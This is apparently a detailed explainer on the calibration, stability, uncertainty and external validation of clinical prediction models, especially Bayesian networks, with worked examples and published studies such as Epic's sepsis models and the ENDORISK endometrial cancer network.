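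Suppose a patient has a prior risk of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and two findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 5. A network with no arrow between the findings calculates odds of 25 to 9, or a risk of 74%. If the second finding only repeats the first, as when one node records a shadow on an X-ray and the other records a doctor's note about the same shadow, the correct odds are 5 to 9, or a risk of 36%. Many real pairs fall between these two cases. For example, if the second finding still doubles the odds among patients who have the first, the correct risk is 53%.

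Double counting also makes low risks too low. If both findings are absent, the network predicts a risk of 3.3%, but the correct risk is 5.8%. The network's calibration slope is exactly 0.5, and its average prediction is 13% in a population where 10% have the disease.

Adding patients reduces the error from sparse rows, but it corrects double counting only if it leads the analyst to change the diagram. If the two findings stayed unconnected, a network fitted to 50,000 patients would still have a calibration slope of 0.5. Small cohorts tend to cause both problems, because a structure search with few patients misses arrows. An assessor can check for double counting by comparing predicted and observed frequencies among patients who have several related findings.

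### Why calibration does not settle one patient's risk

Suppose a network gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk of an event. Half of them have a condition that the network has no node for, and their risk is 35%, while the risk for the others is 5%. Twenty patients have the event, so the network is perfectly calibrated for this group, but 20% is the wrong risk for every patient once a doctor knows who has the condition.

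This is an example of the reference class problem. A patient belongs to many groups, and the risk depends on which group the analyst uses. In the three-node network, the correct risk is 25% for patients with the symptom and 73% for those who also test positive. Barreñada and colleagues conclude that a truly individual risk does not exist. A predicted risk always describes a group of patients with the same recorded values.

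Even if a patient's risk of an event is known to be 20%, it is uncertain whether the event will happen. This uncertainty is called aleatoric, and a better model with the same predictors cannot remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about whether 20% is the right figure, and it comes from a lack of knowledge. Barreñada and colleagues divide it into three parts. Estimation uncertainty comes from the limited number of patients, model uncertainty from the choice of method and predictors, and applicability uncertainty from differences in measurement and population.

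In the ovarian tumour experiment, a larger training cohort removed most of the estimation uncertainty but little of the total uncertainty. The same pattern appears in how often the models disagreed on whether a patient's risk reached 10%, a common threshold for advanced surgery.

| Uncertainty included | Models against the majority, 400 training patients | Models against the majority, 10,000 training patients |
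|---|---|---|
| estimation only | 6% | 1% |
| all sources | 12% | 11% |

These are averages over 100 patients, and for some patients the models split almost evenly. Some of the disagreement comes from models that no careful analyst would use. Even with 10,000 training patients, a few were badly calibrated, and some would have led to worse decisions than using no model. But every model used the same six predictors, and varying them would have added disagreement. A model can still improve decisions across a population even if another equally good model would treat some patients differently. Barreñada and colleagues want doctors to use the estimates to inform decisions, not dictate them.

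### Bootstrap instability plots

An analyst with a single cohort can still measure estimation uncertainty. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, recommend the following procedure:

1. Fit the model to the cohort and record each patient's predicted risk.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample of the same size from the cohort.
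3. Repeat the whole modelling process on that sample, including any selection of predictors.
4. Use the new model to predict the risk of every patient in the original cohort.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 200 times.

The instability plot shows each patient's original prediction on the horizontal axis and their bootstrap predictions on the vertical axis. A tall column of points means the patient's predicted risk depends heavily on which patients happened to be in the cohort. For a network, step 3 includes re-estimating the probability tables and, unless clinicians fixed the diagram in advance, relearning the arrows.

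Riley and Collins compared bootstrap predictions with the original model's predictions in GUSTO-I, a trial data set of 40,830 heart attack patients, 2,851 of whom died within 30 days. With all the patients and seven predictors, the two sets of predictions differed by 0.3 percentage points on average. With a random subset of 300 patients, 21 of whom died, the average difference was 3 percentage points, and one patient with an original predicted risk of 50% had bootstrap predictions ranging from 10% to 80%.

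In a sample of 752 patients, the minimum under Riley's sample-size criteria for seven predictors, patients given a 40% risk by the original model still had risks from about 20% to 60% across the bootstrap models. The criteria are designed to achieve good overall performance and do not guarantee a stable risk estimate for each patient.

Whether instability matters depends on the decision. In *Predicting 7-year-olds mental health in the perinatal period*, a child with a predicted risk of 20% had bootstrap risks from 10% to 30%. All of these exceeded the study's 8% threshold for high risk, so the child's classification stayed the same.

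### Retraining neural networks on 500 and 5,000 patients

Some models give different predictions even when an analyst refits them to the same patients. Neural networks start from random weights and process the records in random order, so a new random seed produces a new model. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, measured the effects of changing the seed and of drawing new patients. They simulated an outcome with five predictors, three of which mattered, trained each type of model 100 times, and applied every version to the same 10,000 patients.

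The table gives the span of the middle 95% of predictions, in percentage points, for patients with a true risk between 40% and 50%.

| Model | New patients each time, 500 | New patients each time, 5,000 | Same patients, new seed, 500 | Same patients, new seed, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 26 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 39 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 49 | 15 | 14 | 9 |

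All three models classified between 73% and 74% of patients correctly on average, so accuracy did not reveal the differences between them. Miller and Blume also calculated a flip rate, the share of pairs of retrained models that put a patient on opposite sides of the decision threshold. For the patients in the table, whose risks were just below the threshold of about 53%, the flip rate across new training sets of 500 patients was 30% for logistic regression and 40% for the two-layer network. With 5,000 training patients, the rates fell to 10% and 16%. Patients with risks far from the threshold almost never changed sides.

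Miller and Blume say that random seeds can cause about as much instability as new training data. Their results do not support this for 500 patients, where the two-layer network's span was 14 points with new seeds and 49 with new patients. The claim is more reasonable for 5,000 patients, where the spans were 9 and 15 points.

They repeated the comparison on GUSTO-I, again with 500 and 5,000 training patients. The neural networks were also less stable than logistic regression here, but mostly for high-risk patients. The death rate and the decision threshold were both about 7%, which meant that much of the variation was too far above the threshold to change a decision. Even logistic regression can be unstable with as few as 500 patients. In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) fitted a penalised logistic regression to 500 GUSTO-I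 patients, 35 of whom died. One patient had a predicted risk of 24%, with a 95% interval from 8% to 58%.

Fitting a Bayesian network with a fixed diagram and complete records requires no random seed, because counting the same patients always gives the same tables. The seed can change the result if the structure search or the EM algorithm starts from random values.

### Remedies and the data they need

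The usual remedies for overconfidence change different things, and some need patients whom the analyst has not used for fitting.

| Remedy | What it changes | Patients needed beyond the fitting cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage | pulls weights or table rows towards a common value | none |
| Recalibration | adjusts all predictions by a fitted intercept and slope | a separate group with enough events to estimate both |
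| Temperature scaling | adjusts all predictions by one number | a separate group, somewhat smaller |
| Averaging over networks | averages the predictions of many plausible networks | none |
| Conformal prediction | replaces a probability with a set of possible outcomes | a separate group from the population of future patients |

Shrinkage, including the priors for table rows, only partly makes up for a small cohort. Riley and Collins fitted a model to data from 752 patients with 27 candidate predictors, 20 of which were noise. A common penalty, the LASSO, reduced the average difference between bootstrap and original predictions from 3.8 to 2.9 percentage points. Patients with an original predicted risk of 30% still had bootstrap predictions from about 10% to 60%.

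Recalibration corrects a model's predictions with the same regression that measures the intercept and slope. If that regression gives a = 0 and b = 0.6, the analyst replaces each predicted 80% with 70%. Analysts also use recalibration to adapt a model to a new population. Setting patients aside for recalibration can do more harm than good. When Riley and Collins split 752 patients into 452 for fitting a random forest and 300 for recalibrating it, the average difference rose from 1.9 to 4.5 points.

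Recalibration also gives the same correction to everyone with the same predicted risk. Suppose one patient has two independent findings, another has two findings that carry the same information, and each finding has a likelihood ratio of 5. The network predicts a 74% risk for both patients, which is correct for the first, but the second patient's correct risk is 36%. No choice of intercept and slope can give the two patients different risks. The analyst has to add the missing arrow between the repeated findings or combine them into one node.

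Temperature scaling divides the log odds by a single number T, chosen so that the predictions best fit the separate patients. With several possible diagnoses, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to 1. A T above 1 makes predictions less extreme. In *ProbMedTOD*, Saley, Gurnani and colleagues (2026) fitted temperatures of 4.99 and 6.85 to their diagnostic networks, a sign that the networks were heavily overconfident.

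For a yes-or-no event, temperature scaling is recalibration with a slope of 1/T and no intercept. It therefore pulls every risk towards 50%, which is a poor target for a rare event. The network that counted one finding twice had a slope of 0.5, which suggests a T of 2. This would change its predictions from 74% and 3.3% to 62% and 16%, but the correct risks are 36% and 5.8%. The average prediction would rise to 22% in a population where 10% have the disease. Adding an intercept corrects both risks exactly.

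The analyst can account for uncertainty about the arrows by averaging the answers from the bootstrap networks, or by weighting each network's answer by the network's probability given the records. In an example from the 2025 paper by Riley and colleagues, a single regression model estimates a patient's risk of prostate cancer at 5.1%, while the average over bootstrap models is 4.7%. The patient wants a biopsy at a risk of 5% or more, so averaging changes the recommendation. The change matters little, though, because the two options are almost equally good for someone so close to the threshold.

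Averaging does not help much when nearly all the networks contain the same error. In the three-node example with milder inflammation, only about 7% of the bootstrap networks include the arrow from symptom to test, so the average risk for a patient with both findings would still be above 70%, when the correct figure is 63%.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of outcomes that includes the true one with a chosen probability. The analyst sets aside n patients and gives each a score, which is 1 minus the probability the network assigned to the patient's actual outcome. The analyst then sorts the scores in ascending order and uses the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off, where α is the acceptable error rate. With 99 patients and an error rate of 10%, that is the 90th score. The set for a new patient contains every outcome whose score would be no higher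 than the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.75, a patient with a predicted risk of 90% gets the set "event", and a patient with a risk of 10% gets "no event". A patient with a risk of 73% gets both outcomes, meaning the network cannot rule out either at this error rate.

The guarantee is

P(the new patient's outcome is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

The coverage guarantee of split conformal prediction holds for any number of patients and any model, even a badly overconfident one. It requires the new patient and the patients set aside for calibration to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally probable. Independent random draws from one population meet this condition. The analyst must also fit the model without using the patients set aside.

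However, the probability is an average over all patients. If 10% of patients have the event, a method that always answers "no event" is right for 90% of patients but misses every event. A separate cut-off for each outcome solves this, because the guarantee then applies separately to patients with and without the event. But the cut-off for the event depends only on patients who had it. At an error rate of 10%, the analyst needs at least nine such patients before the method can exclude the event. Even with 50, the sets could include anywhere from about 81% to 97% of future events, depending on which 50 patients the analyst set aside. The example cohort has only 50 events, and the network needs them for its tables.

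### What an interval leaves out

Riley and colleagues argue that models' predictions should be presented with their uncertainty, and the patient groups they consulted generally wanted to know it. They accept that intervals can confuse or worry some patients, and leave doctors to judge when to mention them. A more basic limitation is that these intervals reflect only chance variation. A bootstrap interval describes how much a prediction would vary across cohorts drawn in the same way, so it leaves out any bias in how the hospital selects patients, which all those cohorts would share.

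In the earlier biopsy example, 168 patients had a biopsy, and about 50 of them had the symptom. Half of those 50 had the disease, but the true risk for patients with the symptom was 25%. A 95% interval for the risk estimated from these 50 patients would run from about 36% to 64%. With 100 times as many patients chosen for biopsy in the same way, the interval would narrow to about 49% to 51%, making the wrong estimate look almost certain.

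Riley and colleagues acknowledge that both the interval and the prediction may be unreliable if the data do not represent the patients who will use the model. A wide interval is still a good reason to distrust a prediction, but a narrow one shows only that chance variation is small. Conformal prediction has the same limit because it assumes that new patients are exchangeable with those set aside for calibration, which is not true when the new patients are at a district hospital and the calibration patients were at a specialist one.

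The limits calculated earlier for missing test results (62% to 75%) show how far one kind of bias could move an answer, but they do not account for chance. An analyst should report such limits alongside the bootstrap interval.

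## Testing and adjusting the model in another population

A network that is well calibrated at the specialist hospital may perform differently at a district hospital. Researchers test this through external validation, in which they apply the model unchanged to patients from another place or time and compare its predictions with the outcomes. If the model fails, the right repair depends on how the two populations differ.

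### What can change between populations

In *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of change. In a covariate shift, the recorded findings are more or less common than before. In a concept shift, patients with the same findings have a different risk. For a network, it helps to specify the change more precisely, because each change makes particular tables wrong.

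| What changes | Example | Tables that become wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome frequency | fewer patients have the disease | the disease's own table |
| Patient mix | patients are younger | the table for age |
| Measurement | the laboratory uses a different test kit | the test's table |
| Treatment practice | doctors treat earlier and prevent some events | the treatment's table, or the event's if treatment is not a node |
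| Relation between findings and outcome | a risk factor raises the risk less than before | the event's table |

Suppose the district laboratory's kit is positive in 20% of healthy patients instead of 10%, and nothing else differs. A patient with the symptom and a positive test then has a 57% risk, but the network estimates 73%. The network's estimate of 25% for a patient with the symptom and no test result is still correct.

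### Correcting for a different outcome frequency

A change in frequency alone has an exact correction. In odds form, Bayes' theorem is

odds(event | findings) = odds(event) × P(findings | event) / P(findings | no event)

If the findings are distributed as before among patients with the event, and as before among patients without it, the ratio on the right stays the same. Only the first factor changes, so

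new odds = old predicted odds × (new overall odds / old overall odds)

At the specialist hospital 10% of patients have the event, so the odds are 0.111. If 3% have it at the district hospital, the odds there are 0.031, and the correction multiplies every patient's odds by 0.278. A predicted risk of 30% has odds of 0.429, which the correction lowers to 0.119, a risk of about 11%. In the three-node network, changing the probability in the disease's table from 10% to 3% has the same effect.

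The condition matters, because the event can be rarer for another reason. Suppose the risk depends on a single risk factor.

| | Specialist hospital | District hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the risk factor | 50% | 6.25% |
| Risk with the factor | 18% | 18% |
| Risk without the factor | 2% | 2% |
| Overall frequency of the event | 10% | 3% |

The frequency has again fallen from 10% to 3%, but only because fewer patients have the risk factor. The original predictions are still right, so the odds correction would wrongly reduce a prediction of 18% to 6%.

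An analyst can partly check the condition without knowing any outcomes. With the disease's table set to 3%, the three-node network implies that 21% of district patients have the symptom and 12% would test positive. If the district hospital tests everyone and 30% are positive, something besides the disease's frequency has changed. A result that matches the 12% is weaker evidence that only the frequency changed, because two other changes can cancel each other out.

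### Selection diagrams

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed selection diagrams to record such assumptions. The analyst starts with a causal diagram that applies to both populations and adds a square with an arrow into every variable whose table may differ between them. Leaving a variable without a square is a claim that its table is the same in both. If P* stands for probabilities at the district hospital, the joint probability there is

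P*(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ P*(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ) over variables with a square × ∏ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ) over the others

The analyst relearns the tables in the first product and keeps those in the second. If only the disease frequency differs, the square points at the disease, and the analyst relearns one of the five probabilities in the three-node network. If the test kit is new, the square points at the test, and the analyst relearns two.

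The diagram can also show that a prediction needs no correction. In the risk-factor example, the square points at the risk factor. Once a doctor knows whether the patient has the factor, knowing which hospital the patient is in doesn't help predict the event, so the 18% applies at both hospitals.

All this requires arrows that represent causes. Suppose a program had drawn the arrow from the symptom to the disease. The network would then store the frequency of the symptom (24%) and the risk of disease with and without the symptom (25% and 5.3%). If the disease frequency fell to 3%, all three stored values would be wrong, because the correct values would now be 21%, 8.5% and 1.5%. Clinicians therefore have to check the direction of any arrow a program has drawn.

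Deciding where to put the squares is also partly a matter of judgment. The hospital node that Zanga and colleagues added to their endometrial cancer network serves a similar purpose, and a program selected its arrows from the data. But a program that misses weak arrows in a small cohort will also miss some differences between hospitals.

### Causes and consequences as predictors

Selection diagrams suggest that a model should transport better if its predictors are causes of the outcome. The outcome's risk given its direct causes does not depend on how common those causes are, as long as the outcome's conditional probability table stays the same. Its risk given its consequences, however, depends on how common the causes are and on anything else that affects the consequences.

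Fehr, Piccininni and colleagues (2023) tested this by simulation in *Assessing the transportability of clinical prediction models for cognitive impairment*. They drew a causal diagram from the medical literature, estimated the strength of its causal links from 1,737 participants in an Alzheimer's study, and simulated populations of 10,000. Some models predicted impairment from its direct causes, such as age, education and the protein tau, and others from its consequences, such as brain volumes and the score on a short cognitive test. They trained the models on one population and tested them on others with a lower average age, a rarer risk gene or a different process generating tau.

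The integrated calibration index (ICI) measures calibration as the average absolute difference between predicted risk and observed frequency. When the mean age fell from about 73 to 35, the ICI worsened by 0.009, or about one percentage point, for a logistic regression on causes and by 0.300 for one on consequences. The gap was much smaller in the population with the rarer gene, at 0.008.

The odds correction could not have fixed the 30-point error, because the share of people with impairment hardly changed (70.0% to 68.3%). But the average cognitive score rose from 27.3 to 29.6 out of 30. Younger people scored higher for reasons unrelated to impairment, so the same score no longer meant the same risk. The error was hard to detect from the AUC, which, for models using consequences, fell by 0.02 in this population and rose by 0.03 in two of the others.

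The simulation's design favoured the cause-based models because they could use age, the gene and tau, and the team never changed how those causes produce impairment. A difference in an unrecorded cause would have harmed these models too. The size of the effects is also unrealistic, since a population with a mean age of 35 does not have a 68% rate of impairment.

The result is also no reason to discard symptoms and tests. Models that used every variable had the highest AUC, and their ICI worsened by only 0.031 in the youngest population. Most diagnostic findings are consequences of a disease, and a doctor would have little evidence for a diagnosis without them. A causal network can use both causes and consequences, with the consequences in separate tables that the analyst can relearn.

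### Two cancer models at other hospitals

In real validations, several things usually change at once. In *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used data from 580 lung cancer patients at one Chinese hospital to fit a model of lung inflammation after radiotherapy. They then applied it to 100 patients at another centre. The inflammation developed in 31% of the first group and 25% of the second. The AUC was 0.72 in the second group, against 0.71 in the first, and the calibration slope was 1.13. But the intercept was −1.04, which means the predicted odds were nearly three times too high.

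Chen and colleagues attribute this to a lower baseline risk at the second centre and suggest that adjusting the intercept may be enough. But the fall from 31% to 25% would by itself shift the intercept by only −0.28. The published equations point to another explanation. One updated version, which uses only the average radiation dose to the lungs, predicts a 47% risk at the mean dose of the 580 patients, although 31% of them developed the inflammation. An ordinary logistic regression would not do this, but it would happen if the software had given the two outcomes equal weight during fitting, which pushes the average prediction towards 50%. Lowering that average from 50% to 25% takes an intercept of −1.10, close to the one observed.

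The full model's Brier score at the first hospital fits this explanation. It was 0.215, slightly worse than the 0.213 from assigning every patient the average risk, even though the paper reports perfect calibration there. If the explanation is right, most of the error existed before the model was tested elsewhere. The slope is also less reassuring than it looks, because with 25 events its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 1.7.

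Bertsimas and colleagues studied patients at six centres in the United States, Europe and Japan who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. Among patients treated by surgery alone, the share alive without recurrence after five years ranged from 22% to 62%. The team trained models at each centre and tested them at the others.

A model trained at Johns Hopkins, where recurrence was common, had an ICI below 0.10 in Rotterdam and Yokohama, where recurrence was also common. In Graz, where recurrence was much rarer, the model's ICI was nearly 0.35. Researchers who had tested the model only in Rotterdam and Yokohama would have thought it ready for general use.

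Much of that error is probably in the predicted average. Five-year recurrence-free survival was 22% at Johns Hopkins and 62% in Graz, so a model that reproduced the Johns Hopkins average would be about 40 points too low in Graz. Patients in Graz had fewer metastases (1.1 on average against 2.9), but the model already included the number of metastases, so their better outcomes must come partly from a factor the model did not include or from a different relation between the findings and recurrence.

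Bertsimas and colleagues suggest that a hospital choosing between published models should pick the one from the cohort with the most similar outcome frequency. This rule is easy to apply because it needs only an overall recurrence rate. For surgery alone, the difference in outcome frequency between two centres had a correlation of 0.80 with the ICI, though this is partly arithmetic, since such a difference itself causes calibration error. A model chosen this way may still not be useful. The model trained in Graz was well calibrated in Cleveland but gave nearly everyone a risk between 20% and 45%, too narrow a range to help much with treatment decisions.

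They also tried to make models more general during training by giving more weight to patients whose risks were under-represented compared with a published meta-analysis. Average calibration at the other centres improved for models trained on three of the five surgery-alone cohorts and four of the five surgery-plus-chemotherapy cohorts, but ranking hardly changed.

### Epic's models in many hospitals

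Epic Systems supplies electronic health records to a large share of American hospitals, along with prediction models that it trained at a few of them. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled 22 external validations covering more than 2.3 million patients.

| Predicted outcome | Pooled AUC | AUC reported by Epic |
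|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Sepsis | 0.65 | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Death within about a year | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Missed appointment | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The pooled AUC for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) averages over large differences between hospitals. In one study, it ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. The pooled 95% interval, 0.61 to 0.70, applies only to the average across hospitals. A rough calculation from the eleven separate results gives a range of about 0.50 to 0.79 for a new hospital, so the model might be nearly useless there or fairly good. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites published values from 0.47 to 0.83.

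Patel and colleagues could not pool calibration because most of the studies did not report it. This gap matters because a model can have a high AUC and still be poorly calibrated. *External Validation of Epic* (2026) reports that Epic's opioid risk score had an AUC of 0.815 in three health systems but was poorly calibrated, and that it flagged only 185 of the 2,362 patients who later overdosed or were diagnosed with opioid use disorder.

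An Epic spokesperson, quoted in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, replied that most of the studies concerned the company's first-generation models. The spokesperson said the current sepsis model can be adapted to each hospital and pointed to an independent validation at four health systems. Epic also said it already advises customers to validate and customise its models locally.

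*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is that validation. It covers 227,091 hospital encounters and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. The old model scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients and did worse than the new one at every site. Epic is therefore right that the meta-analysis does not describe its current product. But all four health systems had fine-tuned the new model on their own past patients before using it. The study supports this local adaptation, but Wong and colleagues say that they cannot judge how the model would perform without it.

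After adaptation, the model still performed differently from site to site. Detecting 60% of sepsis cases required an alert threshold of 14 on the model's 100-point scale at one health system and 37 at another. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The model did better where more cases began in the emergency department, possibly because sepsis that develops later in a hospital stay is harder to predict. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

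### Antipsychotic response across trials

An earlier psychiatric study, *Why Validation Matters* (Chekroud, 2018), used five trials of antipsychotic drugs, with 1,511 patients and 125 predictors, to predict whether symptoms would fall by at least a quarter in four weeks. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of responders and non-responders classified correctly, which is 50% for guessing. Cross-validation within single trials gave 50% to 74%, but models trained on one trial and tested on the others averaged between 50.5% and 54.2%, only slightly better than guessing.

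The full study, *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024), reached the same conclusion. Models that predicted well within their own trial did no better than chance in others, and training on all but one of the trials to predict the one left out did not help. This was striking because trials with similar protocols should differ less than ordinary hospitals do.

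*Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, a 2025 reply that used trials from the same data provider, argues that having too many predictors for the number of patients is enough to explain the failure. Its models with fewer predictors could be more accurate even when trained on fewer patients. Sample-size calculations also support this explanation. The 2024 models had 217 predictors and were trained on at most about 1,400 patients. If predictive strength is 15% of the maximum, the shrinkage criterion requires about 16,000 patients for 217 parameters, even in the most favourable case, where half the patients have the outcome.

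Overfitting is a weaker explanation for the 74% within one trial, because cross-validation is meant to remove its effect. But with about 300 patients per trial, one high result out of five could be luck. The cohorts may therefore have been too small, too narrow or both, and the trials alone cannot show which.

A second 2025 study, *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, trained separate models on 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 with a first episode of psychosis, then tested each model on the other group. Balanced accuracy for remission was between 63.5% and 65.7%, which is modest but clearly better than chance. Models reduced to eight or nine variables did about as well within the original samples. Although these results come from one pair of cohorts, the broad claim that such models do not generalise now looks too strong.

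### Choosing how much to change

When a model fails at a new hospital, the analyst can adjust the intercept, adjust the slope as well, relearn some of a network's probability tables, or refit the whole model. Each option corrects more kinds of error than the one before it and needs more local patients. The table shows which of these changes 500 patients from the district hospital could support if 15 of them (3%) had the disease.

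| Change | What it corrects | What 500 district patients would support |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept, or the disease's own table | wrong average risk | a frequency of 3%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 5% |
| Intercept and slope | predictions that are also too extreme or too similar | a slope that could be 0.4 or 1.6 when the true value is 1 |
| The test's table | a test that behaves differently | a detection rate of 80%, with an interval from 55% to 93% |
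| Full refit with ten weights | changed relations between findings and outcome | too few patients, since the shrinkage criterion requires about 2,490 |

With so few events, only the first change is reasonably safe. Adjusting the slope could add more error than it removes, so the slope is best left alone unless it is clearly wrong.

Chen and colleagues used a closed testing procedure, which selects the smallest change that fits about as well as a full refit. They applied it to the Appelt model, a pneumonitis model that predates the current form of radiotherapy. Changing the intercept from −4.76 to −1.76 left all seven weights as they were. Adjusting the slope then multiplied every weight by 0.62. Neither step can change how a model ranks patients, so the AUC stayed at 0.63. A refit that kept only the lung dose raised the AUC to 0.67. The calibration slope was exactly 1 after the slope adjustment,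 but only because the team measured it on the same patients they used to make the adjustment. An updated model needs testing on new patients, just as a new one does.

For a network, relearning a table is often better than adjusting the final prediction. With the different test kit, the predicted risk is wrong only for tested patients. An intercept fitted to all patients would lower the correct 25% as well as the incorrect 73%. Relearning the test's table corrects the 73% and leaves the 25% unchanged.

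The analyst can also combine the old table with the new data. Suppose the test is positive in 9 of the 15 district hospital patients who have the disease (60%), against 80% at the specialist hospital. Treating the old figure as a prior worth ten patients gives (8 + 9) / (10 + 15), or 68%. How much weight to give the old figure depends on how similar the analyst judges the two hospitals to be.

Fully refitting a complex model can require far more data than a single hospital has. Patel and colleagues report that Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for adapting its second sepsis model. At the sepsis rates of the four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study, 35,000 encounters would include about 770 to 2,500 sepsis cases.

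### Why one successful test is not enough

Wong and colleagues cite *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, a 2023 paper in which Van Calster and others argue that patients and measurements differ between places and change over time, so a successful test shows only that the model worked for those patients in that period. For example, the Johns Hopkins model would have passed a test in Rotterdam but failed one in Graz.

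Using a model can also change the data that later tests rely on. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both, which would make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found no clear change in sepsis rates after the new model was introduced, but the older model had already been sending alerts at the same hospitals.

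Validation is useful, although the title, taken literally, implies that it is pointless. Testing a model at several hospitals shows how much its performance varies, and a model that did well at twenty would deserve more trust at the next than one tested at two. But no number of past tests can rule out a later change, such as a new treatment or laboratory method.

Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run a model silently at first, recording its predictions without showing them to doctors, and to keep monitoring it afterwards. This is slow at a small hospital. If 3% of patients have the event, observing 100 events takes about 3,300 patients, or more than three years at a hospital with 1,000 such patients a year. The hospital can check much sooner whether each finding is as frequent as the network predicts, because that doesn't require outcomes.

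## Applying the checks to a published cancer network

Reijnen and colleagues built ENDORISK, a Bayesian network that estimates, before surgery, the risk that endometrial cancer has spread to a woman's lymph nodes. It also predicts whether she will survive the cancer for five years. Surgeons treat the disease by removing the womb, and the network is meant to help them decide whether to remove or sample lymph nodes in the same operation.

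### 763 patients and 53 confirmed metastases

The team started with 1,199 women treated at ten European hospitals between 1995 and 2013. It had usable biopsy tissue from before surgery for 763 of them. The other women were similar to these 763, except in how often the tumour had invaded the cervix.

ENDORISK uses nine predictors: the tumour's grade in the biopsy, four proteins in the biopsy tissue (the oestrogen receptor, the progesterone receptor, p53 and L1CAM), the blood marker CA125, the platelet count, enlarged lymph nodes on a scan, and abnormal cells in a cervical smear. Only 215 women had a recorded value for all nine.

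| Variable | Share of the 763 women with no recorded value |
|---|---|
| CA125 | 47% |
| Cervical smear | 43% |
| Lymph node status (the outcome) | 35% |
| Scan | 35% |
| Platelet count | 24% |
| Grade in the biopsy | 14% |
| p53 | 9% |

Node status was known for 493 women, 53 of whom (10.8%) had metastases. Under the assumptions used for the example cohort, the shrinkage formula allows about four regression parameters for this many patients. The nine predictors would need ten parameters because grade has three levels, and that would require about 1,160 patients. The team also considered age, body mass index, haemoglobin, white cell count and tumour type, which bring the total to 15 parameters and the required sample to about 1,740 patients. The 15% assumption may be too pessimistic, since later tests gave AUCs from 0.82 to 0.86. With an AUC between 0.80 and 0.85, the formula would allow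 about seven to ten parameters, or five to seven after Pavlou and colleagues' correction for strong models.

The formula is only a rough guide for a network, but ENDORISK's tables also depend on few patients. Any row that describes women with metastases is based on at most 53 confirmed cases. If CA125 is missing as often for these women as for the rest, only about 28 of them have a CA125 result.

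Selective verification is also a concern, because nobody knows how many of the other 270 women had metastases. With no findings entered, ENDORISK gives a risk of 8.6%, about what one would get if 5% of the 270 had metastases. A rate below 10.8% is plausible, since surgeons tend to leave the nodes in women who seem to be at low risk, but the records cannot confirm it.

### From 500 bootstrap diagrams to one network

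Clinicians drew the first version of the diagram from a literature review and expert meetings. It included findings available only after surgery, such as tumour growth into the muscle wall of the womb and into lymph or blood vessels, because these lie on the path from the original tumour to the lymph nodes. ENDORISK treats these findings as unknown when it makes a prediction before surgery. University of Twente's *Clinical decision support for treatment and prognostics of gynecological cancer*, a short description from a developer's research group, counts 18 variables in all.

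The team then ran hill climbing and tabu search on bootstrap samples to learn 500 diagrams, and considered adding arrows with a strength above 0.7. Combining expert opinion with resampling was sensible for a cohort of this size. But the team also used the threshold to exclude variables, including tumour type. Only 49 of the 763 women had a non-endometrioid tumour, a group that includes several aggressive cancers. With so few cases, a low arrow strength is weak evidence that tumour type does not matter. Reijnen and colleagues acknowledge that ENDORISK may not suit rare types.

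They judged each version of the network by its log-likelihood on the training patients, which cannot detect overfitting unless it includes a penalty.

The team filled each gap in the records with the average of 500 samples drawn from the network. They called this multiple imputation, but averaging the samples before fitting leaves only one completed data set. Zanga and colleagues, whose team includes several ENDORISK developers, describe the earlier approach as single imputation and replaced it. In their missing-data study, they also ran hill climbing on records they had filled in once beforehand. The resulting diagram fitted worse than those from the other two methods, both on the patients used for the search and on those held back.

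### Four findings and a risk of 77.7%

The paper illustrates ENDORISK with a woman who has a grade 2 tumour, L1CAM in the biopsy, abnormal cells in the smear and a raised CA125. Entering these findings raises her estimated risk of metastases from 8.6% to 77.7%.

The published frequencies show how many such women the network could have learned from.

| Finding | Women with the finding, of those with a recorded value | Share |
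|---|---|---|
| Grade 2 in the biopsy | 173 of 655 | 26.4% |
| L1CAM positive | 79 of 744 | 10.6% |
| Abnormal smear | 27 of 433 | 6.2% |
| Raised CA125 | 90 of 408 | 22.1% |

If the four findings were independent, about 0.04% of women would have all of them (0.264 × 0.106 × 0.062 × 0.221), or an expected 0.3 patients in a cohort of 763. Aggressive tumours tend to produce several of these findings together, so the true number may be higher. Ten times the expected number would still be only three patients, and the true number cannot exceed the 27 women with a recorded abnormal smear.

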